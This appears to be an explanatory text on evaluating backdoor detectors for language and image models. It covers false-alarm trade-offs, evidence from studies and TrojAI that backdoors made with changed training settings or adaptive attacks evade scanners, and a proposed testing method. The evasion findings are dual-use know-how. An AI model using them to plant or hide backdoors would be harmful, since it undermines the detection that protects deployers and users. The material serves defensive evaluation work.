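Customers who write in a second language, or who ask about an order number or an unfamiliar product, are more likely to trigger false alarms.

Suppose 5% of messages have such unusual wording. Each of two detectors flags 10% of these and about 0.5% of all others, so its overall rate is still about 1%. Even if the detectors' errors are otherwise independent, both will flag about 530 innocent messages a day instead of the expected 100. About 95% of these will have the unusual wording. Requiring two alarms therefore reduces the total number of false alarms but concentrates the remaining ones on the same people.

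Blocking is particularly bad for these customers, since they can't reword their own name or order number. The firm could answer the question and delay only the refund. Having a person review the message avoids a wrong refusal, but the customer has to wait and a stranger reads what they wrote.

### When another detector is worth running

Acting on an alarm from either of two independent detectors catches 0.9 more triggered prompts a day than using one detector, and adds 9,900 false alarms a day. Ignoring its running cost, the second detector is worth adding in this way if one missed attack does more harm than 11,000 false alarms. If a false alarm costs 50 cents in staff time and annoyance, the break-even point is $5,500 per attack. That would justify adding the detector to prevent a leak of the customer database, but not a $40 refund. If the only response to an alarm is a short delay that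 costs one cent, the break-even point falls to $110.

For attacks that cost less than the break-even amount, requiring both alarms is better than relying on one. The firm can use different rules for different actions. It might delay a small refund only if both detectors raise an alarm, but withhold access to customer records if either does.

An alarm is also more likely to be correct if the detector covers several threats. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) tested one monitor on three families of threat, including seven backdoor attacks. If 1,000 of the million daily prompts contained an attack of some kind, about one in 12 alarms from a detector with the same 90% and 1% rates would be correct.

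Before adding a second detector, the firm can run both on a day's prompts, nearly all of them innocent, and count how many both flag. A count near 100 would suggest that their false alarms are independent, while a count in the thousands would mean that the second detector does much less to reduce them. To learn whether the detectors also miss the same attacks, the firm needs triggered prompts, which usually means planting its own backdoors.

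## Do results against known opponents carry over to unknown ones?

A firm that plants its own backdoors can measure how well its detectors catch them, but a real attacker will have used a different trigger and perhaps a different method of inserting the backdoor. People who think triggers leave measurable traces expect good results to carry over, because every working backdoor has to change what the model does. Skeptics suspect that the results depend on the few standard attacks that most researchers use. The same doubt applies to tests of attacks, since an attack that beat every detector in a paper may still fail against the one the firm runs.

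### What a test result covers

When researchers report that an attack "evades detection", they mean that most of its triggered prompts scored below the thresholds they chose on the detectors they tested. Suppose the prompts score about 0.6 on a detector with a threshold of 0.7. A firm that runs the same detector with a threshold of 0.5 would catch them. A firm with a different detector learns very little from the result.

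The claim that a detector "detects backdoors" is just as limited. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built *TrojanZoo*, a public collection of attacks and defenses for image classifiers, and tested STRIP against eight of the attacks. They held the false positive rate at 5% and used 100 pairs of triggered and clean images for each attack. STRIP caught 99% of the triggered images from one attack and 91% from another, which would have looked excellent if they had tested only those two, but it caught only 7% to 34% from the other six.

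Most scanners of whole models failed to find the attack that STRIP caught 99% of the time, so how hard it was to detect depended on the kind of detector.

### The same detectors on slightly different backdoors

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence on language models in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*. They tested three detectors that scan a whole model before release. Two of them, DBS and PICCOLO, search for a string that would make the model mislabel clean text, a method called trigger inversion. The third, Meta Classifier, calculates five statistics for each layer's weights, such as the average and the maximum, and learns from 100 example models how these statistics differ between clean and backdoored models.

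All three did fairly well on a standard benchmark of 140 models from TrojAI. They caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored models and passed 83% to 100% of the clean ones.

Yan and colleagues then trained new backdoored models, varying how intensely they learned from the poisoned data. Benchmarks normally use a moderate intensity because it plants a strong backdoor efficiently, but an attacker may not care about efficiency. The team tested one higher and one lower intensity against all three detectors, without tuning either to a particular detector. The backdoors still worked on at least 74% of triggered texts, and accuracy on clean texts stayed within two percentage points of a clean model's.

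The table shows the share of backdoored models that each detector caught, averaged over rare-word, sentence and grammatical triggers:

| Detector | Forum posts, usual training | Forum posts, two changed versions | Movie reviews, usual training | Movie reviews, two changed versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | 90% | 43%, 57% | 60% | 24%, 37% |
| PICCOLO | 62% | 40%, 53% | 2% | 0%, 31% |
| Meta Classifier | 100% | 0%, 82% | 50% | 33%, 73% |

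Each change made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. The worst case was Meta Classifier on the forum posts, whose detection rate fell from 100% to 0% for all three kinds of trigger. Yan and colleagues found that the weight statistics of these models were far from those of the detector's training examples, whose backdoors had been made in the usual way.

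The searches failed for other reasons. In some models, the search had too little information to find the trigger. In others, the true trigger worked well enough for an attacker, but its effect was too weak by the detector's measure to count as suspicious.

An attacker couldn't rely on these changes, though. The change that reduced Meta Classifier's detection rate to 0% on the forum posts also raised PICCOLO's from 5% to 93% for rare-word triggers in movie reviews. An attacker who made that change without knowing the detector would have risked making the backdoor easier to detect, which supports the view that not knowing the detector is a handicap.

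A detector can also fail without any change in training intensity. PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models in the TrojAI benchmark but almost none of the team's movie-review models that had the usual training.

Most of these models were small text classifiers. The team also tested Meta Classifier on Llama 3.2 1B, a small text-generating model, where its detection rate fell from 77% to 17% and 7%. They did not test any detector of individual prompts, and they suggest that monitoring a model in use may be more reliable where a firm can afford it. Adding more varied examples to Meta Classifier's training set might fix this weakness, but the team did not try it.

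### Failures that need no clever attacker

*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022), an older study of image classifiers, found similar problems. It tested three well-known scanners using only the kinds of backdoor they were designed to catch.

One of them, Neural Cleanse, works out the smallest change that would push any image into a given label, and repeats this for every label. A label with a backdoor should need an unusually small change. The scanner puts the sizes of these changes in a list L and calculates an anomaly index:

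A = |min(L) − med(L)| / (1.4826 · med(|L − med(L)|))

Here med is the median, and an index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor. Suppose a classifier has only two labels, and the changes have sizes 10 and 90. The median is 50, and both sizes are 40 away from it. The index is 40 / (1.4826 · 40), or about 0.67. Any two different sizes give the same index, because both are equally far from their median. Neural Cleanse therefore can't flag a backdoor in a classifier with two labels.

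The scanner also struggled with large models. Qiu and colleagues gave it a clean and a backdoored model for each combination of four architectures and two datasets, and it classified both models correctly in only one of the eight cases. Another scanner, MNTD, had a good AUROC but could not reliably determine whether an individual model had a backdoor, which is what a buyer needs to know.

Whether results carry over may also depend on when the attacker plants the backdoor. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) studied the Gaperon models, which acquired their language-switching triggers in pretraining. It argues that detectors of abnormal activations may miss such backdoors if the backdoors work through the model's normal mechanisms. Many test backdoors come from fine-tuning, so good results on them might not carry over to backdoors planted in pretraining. But this concern comes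 from one family of models. Antoun and colleagues found features in the same family that revealed the triggers perfectly, although they needed triggered prompts to find these features.

### What 183 papers tested

Narrow testing is common. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews 183 papers on backdoor defenses, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025, and records the datasets, models, attacks and assumptions used in each.

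Researchers tested more than 73% of the defenses on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs). Abad and colleagues describe this figure in two ways, so it is unclear whether the researchers also used other datasets. Only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet, which has larger and more varied pictures. The five most common attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier.

About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker. The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. Only nine papers reported how conspicuous their test attacks were.

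To find out how much these choices matter, the team ran 15 defenses against five attacks on three image datasets, with four model architectures and several amounts of poisoned data. They planned more than 3,000 experiments and completed 2,798, which took over 170 days of computing time.

Results on easy datasets often did not carry over to ImageNet. A defense called PDB kept the attack success rate below 10% on MNIST with about 99% clean accuracy, but it failed completely on ImageNet. Only Meta-Sift did well there, reducing attack success to less than 1% while keeping clean accuracy at about 71%.

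Defenses that did well on the hard dataset didn't always do well on an easier one. On CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 categories, models protected by Meta-Sift classified only 9% to 13% of clean images correctly. When the team repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate also varied a lot by chance for more than half of the defenses.

Abad and colleagues used each defense's default settings, so careful tuning might have produced better results. Their experiments covered only images, and most of the defenses try to remove a backdoor rather than flag a triggered input. The figures therefore don't predict how well ONION or UniGuardian would work on a new kind of prompt, but they are a good reason to test detectors on more than one kind of data.

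### Tests against an attacker who adapts

Adaptive attacks are a much harder test. Pang and colleagues found that these attacks could evade most individual defenses for image classifiers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that adaptive attacks also defeated most of the defenses it tested against jailbreaks and prompt injections. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which concerns instructions hidden in material a model reads, treats tests with fixed attacks as a useful baseline but not as evidence of security.

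These results don't settle what happens when the attacker doesn't know the detector. A failed adaptive attack is good evidence that the firm's detector is strong, but a successful one doesn't show how well an uninformed attacker would do.

Adaptive tests can also be badly done. A researcher who wants a defense to look good has little incentive to build a strong attack against it, and an attack may fail only because the researcher gave up too soon. The 58% in the review by Abad and colleagues is the share of papers that considered an adaptive attacker, and it doesn't measure how much effort went into the attacks.

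### TrojAI's hidden tests

One way to avoid flattering results is to have someone else choose the test. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency, announced its TrojAI program in February 2019 and started it in 2020. In 2022 it extended the program to more kinds of AI and to removing backdoors. Reese and colleagues report that the program's testers built 19,264 models.

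In a typical round, NIST divided the models into three sets. It published one for teams to develop their detectors on and kept the other two hidden. Teams submitted their detectors as finished programs, which NIST ran on the first hidden set without a network connection. This kept researchers from examining the hidden models or adjusting their detectors by hand during the test.

A team could submit a new version about every 12 hours and see its score, so it could gradually tune its detector to the first hidden set. The second hidden set, the holdout set, was meant to reveal such tuning. Later rounds published fewer models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, to encourage detectors that didn't need many examples.

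Some detectors apparently overfit the published models. In the fourth round, which used image classifiers, one team submitted three versions in a row that did very well on the published models but poorly on both hidden sets. Its next version did worse on the published models and better on the hidden ones. In the examples that Reese and colleagues examined, scores on the first hidden set were not much better than on the holdout set, so teams had apparently not tuned their detectors to the hidden models.

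Testing a detector on hidden models made in the same way as the published ones doesn't show how it handles something new. Analysts therefore tested detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds on models from the other two rounds. All three rounds used image classifiers, but one team's detector did well on models from the third round and poorly on those from the other two. Another team's detectors transferred better as the program went on, so working with varied models may help.

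Reese and colleagues also found that many detectors worked well on new architectures and source datasets but were extremely sensitive to training settings and trigger characteristics. This agrees with the results of Yan and colleagues. A hidden test should therefore include backdoors made with new methods as well as new models backdoored with familiar ones.

### Backdoors that work only sometimes

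TrojAI's official tests mostly used backdoors that worked reliably. In a question-answering round, for example, a backdoored model had to score above 0.75 on triggered questions, where 1 meant it always gave the attacker's answer. A real attacker may accept a much less reliable backdoor, as the attacker did in the experiment by Hu and colleagues.

TrojAI's analysts tested whether detectors also caught weaker backdoors by using models that had failed the entry requirement. These models' scores on triggered questions were mostly between 0.1 and 0.4, and none was above 0.6. The analysts ran every detector that teams had submitted to that round by March 2024. The median drop in AUROC was less than 0.05, so most detectors did nearly as well as before.

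A later round on large language models gave a different result. Four teams had detectors with a perfect AUROC on the official test, which required every trigger to work more than 95% of the time. The analysts then tried 12 models in which every trigger fell short of 95%. The results varied widely, and the worst were close to guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result shows that a perfect score on strong backdoors does not guarantee a good score on weaker ones.

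How the attacker's text was arranged in the poisoned training examples may be a more important difference than the attack success rate. For the same round, analysts trained linear probes to recognize the backdoors, using the layer that worked best in each model. The average AUROC was 0.998 or 0.865, depending on the arrangement, which predicted the probe's performance better than the attack success rate did.

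### A better test

No test can include every unknown opponent, but a tester can include some that the developers have never seen. Suppose a team has six detectors and eight families of trigger, such as rare words, writing styles and topics. A sound test could work as follows:

1. Before development starts, set aside two detectors and three trigger families.
2. Develop attacks and detectors using only the remaining ones.
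3. Set every threshold on clean prompts, then leave it alone.
4. Test against attackers with zero, limited and perfect knowledge of the detector.
5. Run the finished attacks against the two reserved detectors, and the finished detectors on the three reserved trigger families.
6. Report attack success and detection on the same prompts.

The reserved detectors should look for different signs from the others. RAP, for example, would not be much of a test for an attack developed against STRIP, because the two look for similar signs. Similarly, a new rare word is hardly a new family of triggers if the developers have already worked with rare words.

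The team has to set thresholds before testing because, when it tries many versions of a detector, some can look good by chance. Suppose a useless detector has a 5% chance of looking good in a test. If the team tries 20 such versions and reports the best, the chance that the reported one looks good is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the results are independent.

The tester should report results for all three levels of attacker knowledge because each measures something different. The perfect-knowledge test shows the worst case the tester could construct. The zero-knowledge test shows whether the detector works at all, and Abad and colleagues warn that a defense can do well under difficult conditions and still fail against a simple attack. The test with reserved detectors covers an attacker who expects some detector but doesn't know which.

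Reserved triggers and detectors lose their value once developers have seen the results. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a study of defenses against altered images, compares a final adaptive attack to the test data for an ordinary model. If the developers then change the defense, they need a new adaptive attack that accounts for the change. They would also need new reserved triggers or detectors.

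### Counting attacks and alarms on the same prompts

Separate figures for attack success and detection can hide the result that matters most. Suppose an attack works on 60 of 100 triggered prompts when nobody blocks them, and a detector flags 80 of the same prompts. The number of successful attacks that get through could be anything from 0 to 20, depending on which prompts the detector missed. A joint count settles the question:

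| | Attack works | Attack fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Let through | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Here the attacker succeeds on 15% of prompts despite the detector. The detector catches fewer of the attacks that work (75%) than of those that fail (88%).

Some recent papers come close to this kind of reporting. Keenan and colleagues calculated AUROC only from triggered prompts that activated the backdoor and clean prompts that received a normal answer, and they reported the share of prompts that produced the expected behavior. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports that each of 16 tested backdoors worked at least 93% of the time with its trigger and at most 13% without it. These figures show that the detectors were tested on working backdoors.

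If an attacker can choose among several triggers, averages across triggers can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose each of three triggers gets past the detector in 10% of messages. If no two succeed in the same message, an attacker who picks the best trigger for each message would get through 30% of the time. The tester should also report the share of messages in which at least one trigger succeeds.

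### How many prompts are enough

A detector that raises no false alarms on 100 clean prompts might seem to have a false positive rate of zero. But if the true rate were 3%, the chance of seeing no false alarms would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A rate of 3% is therefore still plausible. In general, the highest rate p that is compatible with no false alarms in n prompts, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies:

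(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, p is approximately 3/n. The next table applies this to the firm's million prompts a day:

| Clean prompts tested, with no false alarms | Highest plausible false positive rate | False alarms a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

A firm that can handle only 100 false alarms a day would therefore need to test the detector on about 30,000 clean prompts. It can collect these from its own logs, but the prompts must be independent and resemble future ones. Thirty thousand messages from one summer week may not show how the detector handles Christmas orders, and the firm would learn little more from a thousand near-copies of one message than from the original.

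The same calculation applies to missed attacks. A detector that catches all 20 triggered prompts in a test could still miss up to 14% of similar ones. Testing 1,000 prompts with the same trigger would reduce that uncertainty, but it would give almost no information about other triggers.

Testing more kinds of trigger helps, but a detector that works on all of five randomly chosen trigger families could still, by the same formula, fail on up to 45% of families. Even this figure is too optimistic, because attackers don't choose triggers at random. An attacker may look for exactly the family that most detectors miss, and no sample of past attacks can rule this out. A large clean sample can still give a reliable false positive rate, because customers don't choose their wording to avoid a detector.

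### A detector that nobody has tested

Suppose an attack goes through the whole test and evades both reserved detectors, but the firm runs a third detector that wasn't in the test. If the third detector looks for the same signs as one of the others, the attack will probably evade it too, provided the thresholds are similar. If it looks for a different sign, the test result is little help in predicting whether it would catch the attack.

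The firm can reduce this uncertainty by testing its detector on backdoored models that researchers have already published. It would then know how well the detector works against those backdoors, but a new attacker could still use one that the detector misses. The impossibility results rule out a universal guarantee, even for a detector with a long record of success against older attacks.
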